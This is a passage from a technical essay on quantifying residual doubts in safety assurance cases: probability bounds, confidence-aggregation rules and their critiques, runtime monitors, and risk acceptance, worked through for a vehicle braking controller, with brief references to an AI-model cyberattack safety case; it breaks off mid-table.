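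Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates easier to reproduce. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's answers, by replacing the experts with AI language models. They repeated the procedure ten times for each of eight doubts about the cyberattack case, and the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points. The procedure is therefore fairly consistent, but all ten runs can have the same error. The estimates also cover only how likely each doubt is to be correct, so someone still has to judge the harm.

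Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, recommend judging the knowledge behind an estimate, since a number doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. They call knowledge strong only if it passes four tests:

- The evidence is extensive and points consistently in one direction, and people have actively looked for evidence against the claim.
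- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and people have tried to uncover biases and hidden assumptions.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

The failure rate of a single sensor could pass all four tests if the company had good service records. The 5% share of joint failures would fail the first test if it were one engineer's guess. The reviewers' error rate might fail the third, because the company would be measuring the reliability of its own staff.

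Hafver and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. In their example, a tool found cracks in photographs about as well as human experts did in the same photographs, but the experts might have found more by inspecting the structure in person. This doubt leaves the top claim uncertain, even if the doubt's estimated probability is low. An author may treat an uncertain claim as an assumption only if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it becomes false and respond.

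For the controller, this would mean the company couldn't accept a second sensor failure merely because it was rare. It might have to add a way to detect the failure and stop the vehicle. This is a good demand when the remedy is cheap, but Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on real cases. The method also wouldn't eliminate judgements about risk, because the company could change its claim to "the controller fails to brake on fewer than one trip in a million". With strong enough evidence, it could call this claim true and leave the sensors as they are, but the evaluators would still have to decide whether one in a million was low enough.

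## Adding up the remaining doubts in numbers

The company uses the grades to determine which doubts it may leave in its assurance case, but the grades don't measure how likely the case as a whole is to be wrong. Evaluators may want a single figure for that likelihood. The simplest way to get one is to give each remaining doubt a probability and add the probabilities up.

### An upper bound on the total doubt

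Suppose the top claim is that the controller fails to brake on fewer than one trip in a million. (A claim without a rate wouldn't work here. At 3 in 100 million per trip and 100 million trips a year, two sensors should fail together about three times a year, so the claim that this never happens is almost certainly false.)

Let D, E and I stand for the three kinds of flaw that residual doubts can concern: a step that leaves out a case that matters (D), evidence that doesn't establish its claim (E), and an interior step that doesn't hold for this controller (I). The top claim can be false only if the argument has at least one of these flaws, so

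P(top claim is false) ≤ P(D or E or I).

For any two events, P(D or E) = P(D) + P(E) − P(D and E), where the last term corrects for counting the overlap twice. Leaving that term out can only make the result larger. Doing the same with I gives the bound:

P(top claim is false) ≤ P(D) + P(E) + P(I).

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning for a single argument step, where the doubt in a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its subclaims and side-claim.

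Suppose the company estimates a 1% chance that its argument leaves out an important case, a 3% chance that one of the dismissed alarms was real, and a 0.5% chance that the vehicle's machine instructions differ from the source code it analysed. The chance that the top claim is false is then at most the sum of these, 4.5%, whether or not the doubts are independent. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was correct would be 4.45%. If the two smaller doubts could be correct only when the largest was, that chance would be 3%.

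The true figure may be much lower because a doubt can be correct without making the top claim false. For example, a real error might stop the software so rarely that the controller still meets its limit.

The bound is guaranteed only if the argument is valid, so that true premises and sound steps guarantee the top claim. All the probabilities must also concern the same claim, and none may be too low. The hardest condition to meet is that the company has identified every doubt. An overlooked hazard belongs under D, so the inequality covers it, but the company can enter figures only for doubts it has thought of. If the track record of its hazard analysis suggests a 5% chance that the list is incomplete, and the company leaves this out, it will report a bound of 4.5% instead of 9.5%.

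### Why doubt limits the failure rate

Doubt about an argument also limits how low a failure rate the argument can support. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby described a way to estimate the overall risk R that allows for the chance of being wrong:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + [1 − P(ok)] × R(not ok).

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't.

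For the controller, P(ok) is at least 95.5% and R(ok) is at most one failure to brake in a million trips. If the controller failed on one trip in 1,000 whenever the argument was wrong, the overall risk would be about 46 in a million. Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so a stronger claim about the controller would barely reduce it. To keep the overall risk below two in a million, the company would need to show that the controller fails on no more than about one trip in 43,000 even if the argument is wrong.

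Sometimes nobody can say how bad things would be if the argument were wrong. Experts faced this problem in the early 1990s when they assessed the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in the UK. The original requirement allowed at most one failure in every 10,000 times the reactor needed the system. The experts couldn't agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection.

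In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that people at one stage seemed to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain because they were fairly confident of the more demanding 1 in 10,000. The paper examines when this reasoning is justified.

Let y be the limit that an expert believes the failure probability doesn't exceed, and let x be the expert's doubt about this. The worst case consistent with these beliefs has two parts:

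1. With probability 1 − x, the expert is right. The failure probability is then at most y, so the worst case is exactly y.
2. With probability x, the expert is wrong. The worst case is then a system that fails every time, with a failure probability of 1.

The average of the two is

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

The expert can safely use this figure as the chance that the system will fail the next time the reactor needs it. For the figure to be 1 in 1,000 when y is 1 in 10,000, x can be at most

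(0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009.

The expert therefore has to be 99.91% confident in the stricter limit. At only 99% confidence, the figure is about 1 in 99, which is ten times too high.

The formula is symmetric in x and y, but in practice x is usually much larger. Even if y were zero, the result would still be x. In this worst case, an argument with 1% doubt can't support a failure probability below 1%, however good the system is.

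Residual doubts add to the doubt about the overall claim. Suppose a protection system passes 4,602 representative tests without a failure. A standard statistical calculation then gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands on average. But the calculation assumes that the test oracle never misses a failure and that the tests resemble real use. If assessors are only 98% sure that both assumptions hold, the remaining 2% adds to the 1% statistical doubt, so their total doubt could be 3%.

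Bishop and colleagues concede that the formula is too pessimistic to be useful by itself. A system that failed every time would fail its first test, so even a few successes rule out the worst case. The table shows how the safe figure falls for an expert who starts 99% confident in a limit of 0.0005. In the last column, the expert also believes there is a 90% chance that the system has no faults.

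| Demands without failure | Safe figure | Safe figure with a 90% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

Without some initial confidence that the system has no faults, the figure never falls below the original limit of 0.0005, however long the system runs. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the result depends mostly on that confidence.

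### Leaving residual doubts out, or giving them a number

Bloomfield and Rushby offer assessors two ways to treat residual doubts when calculating confidence. Assessors can ignore the doubts, because the grading has already shown that they are negligible, or they can give each one a number and include it like any other claim. A written justification must then cover the likelihood of harm, its greatest severity and how many times the problem may occur.

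Ignoring residual doubts is consistent with the logical rules, which count them as false. But a doubt can pose negligible risk and still be fairly likely to be correct, as with the 3% chance that an alarm was real. If the company left out all three of its doubts, their contribution would drop from 4.5% to zero. Giving each doubt a number seems safer, at least when the result will support a claim about a failure rate.

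The report is less clear about what that number should measure. In one place it describes the number as confidence that the doubt "will have no impact", but in its conclusion as confidence that the doubt poses only negligible risk. The two can differ widely. If the sensors fail independently, we would expect two to fail on the same trip about three times a year across all customers, so the chance of a year without any such failure is only about 5%. Yet the company might be 98% confident that the risk is below the threshold. The conclusion's wording fits the definition of a residual doubt better, and a company that uses the number in that sense should say so.

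### Two rules that their authors withdrew

Even a case with no residual doubts contains some uncertainty, because the evidence for each claim is rarely conclusive. Assessors who want a figure for confidence in the top claim have to carry this uncertainty up through each step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby originally suggested two rules for this. The product rule multiplies together the confidence in each subclaim. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts in the subclaims and subtracts the total from 1, with a minimum of zero.

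If three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the product rule gives the claim they support a confidence of 0.612. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts their doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 from 1, which gives 0.55. If three claims like this supported a further claim, the product rule would give it a confidence of 0.23 and the sum-of-doubts rule would give it zero.

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two rules. They no longer recommend either for general use. Both produce very low figures near the top of any large argument, and they pay little attention to what the argument is actually about. Logic requires every subclaim to be true, but subclaims can support their parent in different ways, and the new method uses a different formula for each. The December 2025 report compares them for the same three confidences:

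| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Always safe if every subclaim is needed | 0.55 |
| Product | Every subclaim is needed, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Chain | Each subclaim depends on the ones before it | 0.761 |
| Average | The subclaims cover separate, equally important parts of the problem | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | The parts differ in importance (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
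| Containment | One subclaim covers everything the others do | 0.9 |
| Diversity | Each subclaim supports the whole parent claim independently | 0.997 |

(The chain assumes a confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 in the third if both are. For the weighted average, the report's printed sum swaps the last two weights and comes to 0.86.)

The results range from 0.55 to 0.997 for the same three inputs, so the choice of rule can matter more than the evidence. Diversity gives the highest figure because the parent claim fails only if all three lines of support fail. For example, testing and static analysis might each be evidence that a program contains no unreachable code. If the tests alone make assessors 95% confident, the analysis alone makes them 90% confident, and the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

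The calculation then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, confidence in the parent claim drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% that testing gave by itself, although Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little in such a case. A second method that also found nothing wrong can't be a reason to trust the program less. The containment rule avoids this drop because it returns the higher of the two confidences, 95%.

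The average is more problematic for safety claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for arguments that divide a claim over hazards, as the controller's does. Suppose the company is 99% confident in its claim about sensor failures and 80% confident in its claim about software errors. With equal weights, the average is 89.5%. But if the top claim is that neither hazard will cause too many failures, it can't be more than 80% likely to be true, because it includes the claim about software errors. The average seems to measure how much of the company's worry the argument has removed, rather than the chance that the whole claim is true.

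For a claim that requires every hazard to be under control, summing the doubts still gives a valid lower bound, which is 79% here. Bloomfield and Rushby keep both old rules as supplements, because an unexpectedly low result can show where an argument needs more work.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried the two original rules on the part of their cyberattack case that covers detecting a new kind of attack and withdrawing the model within a week. This part had seven components that needed a confidence figure: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim for the step that combined them.

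With illustrative confidences for the seven components, the product rule gave the claim a confidence of about 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards to find what confidence p each component would need for an overall confidence of 95%:

- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.
- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

Seven components have to share a total doubt of 5%, so each can have a doubt of only about 0.7% and needs a confidence of about 99.3%. If a full case had 100 such components, each could have a doubt of only about 0.05%. Barrett and colleagues consider even 99.3% extremely hard to reach for claims about future events, and add that an overall confidence of 95% may be too low for a system that could cause serious harm.

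(They also state that the sum-of-doubts bound assumes the claims are independent. It doesn't, so the requirement can't be blamed on that assumption.)

Withdrawing the rules doesn't solve this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby later returned to the example and classified it as a chain, because the developer must detect an attack before it can update its safety case, and update the safety case before it can withdraw the model. The confidences in the three subclaims were 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming that the earlier stages had succeeded. Multiplying them gives about 22%, the same as the product rule, so for this argument the low figure follows from the inputs.

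Barrett and colleagues also point out that a more thorough case tends to score worse, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the score. The same happens with residual doubts, where a team that misses a doubt reports a better total than a team that records it.

### Can anyone trust the numbers?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal article 2017) challenges the whole practice of calculating confidence. It examines 12 proposed techniques, only two of which came with any empirical assessment. Most of the proposals relied on one worked example with a plausible result, which can't show that a technique gives plausible results in general.

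Graydon and Holloway therefore tried to reproduce each example and then altered it to see whether the result still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques. Three of them bear directly on how people add up doubts:

- **One weak claim among many.** If 19 subclaims have a confidence of 99% and one has 5%, their average is still 94%. The weak claim almost disappears, although it may be the one that matters.
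- **Splitting a claim.** The average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If someone divides the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence.
- **An unreliable list of hazards.** In one technique, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these results arise because the techniques use a single calculation to assess both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first. A subclaim with 5% confidence would never count as true, so the case would fail before anyone calculated an average. They also consider the splitting example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

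The reply deals with the extreme cases but not with the moderate ones. Assessors might well accept a subclaim at 80% as true, and it would lower the average only to about 98% if 19 others were at 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to reveal weak subclaims like this, but it can do so only if people look at the individual figures as well as the total. The answer about test campaigns doesn't cover hazards either. A company that divides "sensor failures" into ten hazards may have separate evidence for each, in which case it has no reason to lower its confidence in any of them.

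In the hazard list example, the new method multiplies confidence in the subclaims, which is 90%, by confidence in the list. If confidence in the list is 99.9%, the result is 89.9%, and if it is 0.01%, the result is 0.009%. The result therefore depends on the side-claim, as it should. But Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, so 0.009% would mean that the system is almost certainly unsafe, whereas a worthless hazard list shows only that the argument has failed to support the claim that the system is safe.

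Hafver and colleagues mention a different formula, which counts ignorance as a probability of 50%. With this formula, a worthless hazard list would leave confidence in the system's safety at about 50%. But they advise against using it because the result would look more precise than people's knowledge can support.

Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose a technique, and ask for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses its results to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby don't meet this demand. Surviving a set of known counterexamples doesn't replace such studies, and the December 2025 report presents no experiment of its own. The report also acknowledges that practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for reducing their judgements to a number.

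Numbers are easier to defend when people use them to compare parts of an argument than when they use them to decide whether to approve a system. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with figures that they admit they "plucked from the air". In a model of software testing, an incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing its tests, mainly because the test oracle was unreliable. Requiring a specification that testers could easily check cut the chance to 13%. The exact percentages mean little, but the model showed that work on the specification could make the tests more informative.

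The company can use its own three doubts in the same way. The dismissed alarms account for 3 of the 4.5 percentage points, so a tool that settled them would remove two-thirds of the total. Better evidence about the machine instructions could remove at most a ninth. The alarms would remain the largest doubt even if the true chance of a missing case were twice the company's estimate.

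## Watching recorded doubts with runtime monitors

With three sensors behind one pane of glass, the risk was five in a million per trip, five times the company's threshold. The company could add a heater to keep mist off the glass, or accept that the glass will sometimes mist over, provided that the vehicle detects this and stops in time. The second option requires a runtime monitor, which checks a stated condition while the system operates and triggers a response when the condition fails.

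In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out that a monitor for claims in a safety case is redundant if the case is sound. Its purpose is to protect people if the case is flawed. A recorded doubt describes one way the case may be flawed, so it is a natural thing to monitor.

### From a doubt to a monitored condition

An engineer has to turn a doubt such as "the sensors might fail together" into something measurable before a computer can monitor it. The table shows how she might do this, with invented figures.

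| Step | For the sensors behind the glass |
|---|---|
| State the assumption in doubt | Nothing disables all three sensors during a trip |
| Choose an observable sign that it has failed | A small lamp and a light detector measure how much light passes through the glass |
| Set a limit | Less than 70% of the light gets through on three readings in a row, one second apart |
| Define the response | Warn the driver and brake gently to a stop |
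| Argue that the response comes in time | Mist takes at least 20 seconds to blind the sensors after the light falls below 70%; detection and braking take 13 |

The readings take three of the 13 seconds. The vehicle takes the other ten to stop from 25 metres per second, if it slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. This leaves a margin of seven seconds, but only if the mist thickens slowly.

The sign also covers fewer conditions than the assumption does. The lamp reveals mist, frost and mud, but low sun could blind all three sensors without changing the reading.

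Littlewood and Rushby advise engineers to take the monitored condition from the safety case rather than from the software's requirements. They argue that critical software usually meets its requirements and that the mistakes are often in the requirements. The controller's software might process the readings from a misted sensor exactly as specified, so a monitor that checked only the processing would not detect the problem.

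Once the engineer has settled these points, she can add them to the record of the doubt. The card that Gohar and colleagues propose has no field for the time available to respond, although the whole plan can depend on it.

### The monitored sensors

Suppose the monitor misses one joint failure in 100, where a miss includes any response that comes too late. The controller then fails to brake only if all three sensors fail and the monitor misses it, so the risk is

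5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1/100 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

This is 5 in 100 million per trip, a twentieth of the threshold. The doubt can now become residual, but its wording has to change to "something may disable all three sensors without the monitor stopping the vehicle in time".

The multiplication is correct only if the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the joint failures themselves. If the company measured that figure by holding a grey card in front of the lamp on a dry day, it would be assuming that the monitor works equally well in the weather that blinds the sensors. That assumption could be wrong, because damp might get into the light detector too.

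The company can test the monitor far more easily than the original claim about the sensors. It would have needed about three million trips to show that joint failures are rarer than one in a million. To test the monitor, it could stage 300 joint failures in a workshop. By the same reasoning, if the monitor caught them all, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100.

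These tests also have to resemble real use, so mist, frost and mud should appear in the workshop in the same proportions as on the road.

The monitor also makes the company less dependent on its weakest figure, the 5% share of sensor failures that come from a common cause. Each sensor fails on one trip in 10,000. Even if every failure disabled all three sensors, the risk with the monitor would be 1/10,000 × 1/100, which equals the threshold of one in a million.

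### Acting at once

The glass monitor acts on the vehicle directly. The best-known design for monitors of this type is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover.

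For example, suppose a simple braking controller takes half a second to react and then slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 40 before it stops. If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle moves 2 metres between checks. The module therefore has to switch while at least 52 metres of clear road remain. If an engineer set the limit at the point of collision, or even at 50 metres, the monitor would detect the danger correctly but too late for the vehicle to stop in time.

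Simplex could also help with the dismissed alarms. The main software could send the decision module a signal 20 times a second, and the simple controller could take over whenever the signal stopped. The company would no longer depend on the driver to brake if the software stopped.

Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines allow a system that needs level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a main channel built to the less demanding level C with a monitor built to level A. This gives developers a reason to build systems this way, because only the monitor, which is the smaller part, needs the most expensive checks.

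### Telling people that the case no longer holds

Other monitors inform the people responsible for the case and do not control the vehicle. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Each indicator has a limit, and people must investigate when the measurement crosses it.

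The company could attach an indicator to its claim that joint failures occur on about five trips in a million. With 100 million trips a year, engineers should confirm about ten such failures a week. They might set the limit at 20. If the failures are independent, chance alone would push the weekly count above 20 only about once in 20 years. If the true rate tripled, the count would exceed 20 in more than nine weeks out of ten. (In reality, misty weather would make failures cluster, so the limit would have to change with the season.)

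This indicator gives an early warning. Even at three times the expected rate, the monitored risk would be only 15 in 100 million per trip, so engineers would have time to look for the cause. An indicator that counted crashes would be easier to interpret but would reveal a problem only after people had been in crashes.

The company also has to connect the indicator to the assurance case. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which people keep up to date throughout a system's life using operational data. In a dynamic version of the controller's case, a count above 20 could automatically change the doubt's status from residual to open. The top claim would become unsupported, and the doubt's owner would receive a message. People would still have to decide whether the vehicles should stay on the road.

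Some researchers go further and calculate a running figure for confidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) explains that a monitor usually reports the system's current state, whereas such a figure predicts how dependable the system will be and can combine the results of several monitors with other information. The glass monitor might report that 85% of the light gets through now, while the confidence figure would estimate the chance that the sensors will keep working for the next ten minutes. That estimate depends on a model of how mist develops, so it can be wrong even when the light reading is correct.

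Barrett and colleagues mention monitoring during operation as one way to manage doubts about the environment after release. Indicators suit these contextual doubts because the environment often changes slowly. If cities install roadside radar, a rising count of disturbed readings might reveal the problem months before it becomes dangerous.

### A monitor that may be free of faults

The calculation for the glass monitor needed a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby found a different calculation for monitors simple enough to have no faults.

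Multiplying the failure rates of two systems that check each other doesn't normally give the rate at which both fail. Experiments have shown that separately developed programs don't fail independently, mainly because some situations are difficult for every program. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each of two programs fails in a tenth of those and never otherwise. Each program fails once in 1,000 situations, so multiplication predicts that both fail once in a million. But if their failures are independent within the difficult situations, both fail in 1% of those, or once in 10,000 situations overall, which is 100 times the prediction.

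Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely the monitor is to contain any fault that could make it miss a failure, rather than how often it misses one. They call a monitor "perfect" if it will never miss a failure, however long it operates. Let f be the rate at which the main system fails and p the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. A failure goes undetected only if the main system fails and the monitor misses it.
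2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so a miss can occur only if the monitor is imperfect.
3. The rate of undetected failures is therefore at most the rate at which the main system fails while the monitor is imperfect.
4. The monitor's perfection doesn't change from one trip to the next. If someone already knows f, learning that the monitor is imperfect tells them nothing more about whether the main system will fail on this trip. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

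rate of undetected failures ≤ f × p.

The bound is cautious because it treats an imperfect monitor as one that misses every failure. If the controller's main software fails on one trip in 10,000 and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, undetected failures occur on at most one trip in 10 million.

As with the dismissed alarms, the average can be misleading. If the monitor is imperfect, the risk in every vehicle could be as high as one in 10,000 per trip.

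The argument also assumes that people know f and p. In practice they have only beliefs about them, and these can be linked. If assessors see the main system fail a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood what it was supposed to do, and trust the monitor less as well. For a simple monitor that checks claims from the safety case, Littlewood and Rushby think assessors can reasonably keep the two beliefs apart. But they add a separate term, M, for failures of anything that the main system and the monitor share:

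rate of undetected failures ≤ M + f × p.

If both depend on a power supply that fails on one trip in two million, M is 5 in 10 million and the total is 6 in 10 million. A separate power supply would reduce the total far more than a monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect, which would reduce it only to 5.1 in 10 million.

The same effect appears in Littlewood and Rushby's example of a reactor with two shutdown systems, either of which can stop it. They suggest a probability of 1 in 100,000 that a common cause defeats both, 1 in 1,000 that the complex system fails when the reactor needs it, and 1 in 100 that the simple one is imperfect. The total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from the common cause. The recommended limit for claims about common causes in UK civil nuclear power is also 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in estimating the probability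 of imperfection, so they chose a cautious value.

A later method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, doesn't assume that beliefs are independent. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the complex system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance of imperfection in the simple one is below 1 in 10,000. They can then be 85% confident that both fail together less than once in 100 million demands. This claim is very strong, but because a 15% doubt remains, it can't by itself show that the average risk is low.

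A system may also not need to be absolutely perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" system, which fails so rarely that the difference from perfection has no practical importance.

### When the monitor acts without need

A monitor introduces a danger that didn't exist before, which is that it may stop the vehicle for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby give this risk its own bound. If p₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, f₂ is the rate of false alarms if it does, and M₂ covers shared parts, then

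rate of false activation ≤ M₂ + f₂ × p₂.

This bound is harder to keep low than the previous one, because a missed failure requires the main system to fail first, whereas a false alarm can happen at any time. If a false alarm is dangerous, they suggest that p₂ might have to be as low as one in a million. If tests show that f₂ is no more than about 1 in 1,000, a p₂ of about 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

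Suppose a false alarm from the glass monitor stops the vehicle on one trip in 100,000, and one such stop in 50 causes a collision. This adds 2 in 10 million to the risk per trip, four times the risk from the joint failures that the monitor misses. Together, the two risks are a quarter of the threshold. Raising the limit from 70% of the light to 80% would make the monitor react to mist sooner but would also stop more vehicles unnecessarily.

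A monitor can cause harm even when it has no fault. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a while when they needed them for the recovery.

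This monitor did what its specification required, so proving it perfect would not have prevented the incident. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers must separately judge how well the monitored sign matches the event of interest. The match varies between occasions, so they measure it as a reliability. The same is true of the lamp on the glass, because even with perfect software, the monitor depends on how closely the lamp's reading matches what the sensors can detect.

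### Where monitoring falls short

An incident in 2005 shows how a shared cause can defeat a monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled how fuel moved between the tanks. The aircraft used whichever it rated as healthier, but a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps.

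A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. Wrongly treating a fuel computer as "healthy" therefore disabled both the fuel supply and the warning. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier, and would probably have caused few false alarms.

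Late detection affects the glass monitor too. A splash of mud can cover the glass in under a second. The vehicle then travels about 200 metres before the monitor has taken its three readings and brought it to a stop. Suppose the workshop tests used only mist, and one joint failure in ten is as sudden as this. The monitored risk is then

5 × 10⁻⁶ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

This is just over half the threshold and 11 times the earlier figure. If the threshold applied to the total risk from all residual doubts, this doubt and ten dismissed alarms would together exceed it. The company would also need to know, once again, how common joint failures are, because the monitor would no longer keep the risk within the threshold if every sensor failure were a joint one.

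A monitor helps only if the system can do something safer when the monitor detects a problem. Shutting down is an option for a reactor but not for an aircraft in flight. Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitored subsystem as one that turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so a larger system has to take over. If the vehicle is in the fast lane or a tunnel, stopping may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. The company would need a different response for such places, with its own argument about timing.

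Indicators fail when people ignore them. With the figures above, the glass monitor would stop vehicles about 15 times in every million trips, and ten of those stops would be false alarms. Engineers who mostly see false alarms may no longer examine each alarm carefully. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year, however, would experience a stop only about once in 67 years, and so would not know what was happening.

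People may also have reasons not to respond. Barrett and colleagues considered this for their AI developer, which was supposed to withdraw its model after a new kind of cyberattack. A successful drill might not show whether the developer would follow the procedure in a real emergency, when doing so would be costly. The language models they used in place of experts estimated a 67% chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, a 69% chance that serious attacks remain undisclosed, and a 71% chance that cyber risks outpace monitoring. These estimates are not observed frequencies, but all three concern people and circumstances outside the monitoring software.

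The monitor also introduces new doubts. A broken lamp is easy to notice because no light gets through, but a light detector stuck at "clear" gives the same reading as clean glass. Suppose the detector sticks on one trip in 10,000 and a garage tests it every 100 trips. It will be stuck on about 0.5% of trips, so the monitor will miss about 1.5% of joint failures instead of 1%. The company could avoid most of these extra misses by testing the detector at the start of every trip.

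The company can deal with such doubts without adding an endless series of monitors for monitors. A stuck detector matters only on the few trips when all three sensors fail, so even a rough estimate of its reliability may be good enough. The company has to be more careful about faults that cause false alarms, because those can stop a vehicle on any trip.

### Dangers that nobody has named

The company could design the glass monitor only because an engineer had thought of mist. She knew what to measure and how long the sensors would keep working. If nobody has identified a danger, the company can't choose a specific sign to monitor, so it has to rely on general signs that something is wrong.

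Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguing that such a combination of checks is adequate. Their safety monitor for autonomous systems has recovery actions and three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the controller, the environment guard could check whether the temperature is within the tested range, the health guard whether the three sensors agree, and the behaviour guard whether the vehicle always has enough clear road to stop. The template also includes a side-claim to justify the combination, since each guard may miss what the others were supposed to catch.

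A monitor that watches for a general sign of failure can detect problems whose causes nobody listed. For example, the signal from the main software stops whether the cause is a division by zero, a damaged chip or something no one anticipated. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* describes a monitor that detects a shift in the camera images a system receives, which could have many causes. Such a monitor may flag unfamiliar images that are harmless and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary.

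General signs also tend to appear later. The lamp can give 20 seconds' warning of mist. A behaviour guard would react to mist, a software error or an unknown fault, but only once the clear distance ahead was already becoming too short. If an unidentified cause made all three sensors report an empty road, their readings would agree and the distance ahead would look sufficient, so a guard that relied on them would raise no alarm.

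## Deciding to accept the remaining risk

Even with its monitors, the controller will sometimes fail to brake. The company can estimate how often, and outside experts can check the estimate, but someone with the power to refuse the risk must still decide whether to accept it. An engineer who calculates that two sensors will fail together on 3 trips in 100 million has not decided that drivers and pedestrians should be exposed to that risk.

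The size of a risk alone doesn't determine whether to accept it. A health service might accept a fairly large risk from a new ambulance dispatch system because the old one is worse, while a regulator might refuse a tiny risk because a £5 part would remove it.

### The evaluators' statement

In Assurance 2.0, evaluators give their decision in the sentencing statement. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it open with the evaluator stating, in the first person, that they judge the system adequately safe, that they judge it unsafe, or that the case is insufficient for a judgement. With the third option, evaluators who haven't seen enough don't have to approve or condemn the system. The evaluator then gives reasons, for example that they understand how critical the decision is and can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim, and explains how the top claim relates to the criteria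 for deployment.

The suggested headings cover whether the evaluator has explored doubts, but not which doubts the evaluator accepts, who will bear the risk or how long the judgement remains valid. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case itself to record every decision to accept a risk, so evaluators could sign a list of the residual doubts along with their statement. Without such a list, it would be hard to tell after an accident whether the evaluators had accepted the dismissed alarms or overlooked them.

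An evaluator may also lack the authority to accept the remaining risk. An auditor might mainly check whether the developers followed the rules, while a technical evaluator might mainly examine how the system works. Either could write an excellent statement about the controller without having the right to expose the public to it.

### Who may accept a risk

The US military ties the right to accept a risk to its size. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers classify each hazard by severity and probability and then read the level of risk from a matrix. A briefing published by NDIA, an association of the US defence industry, gives this version:

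| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
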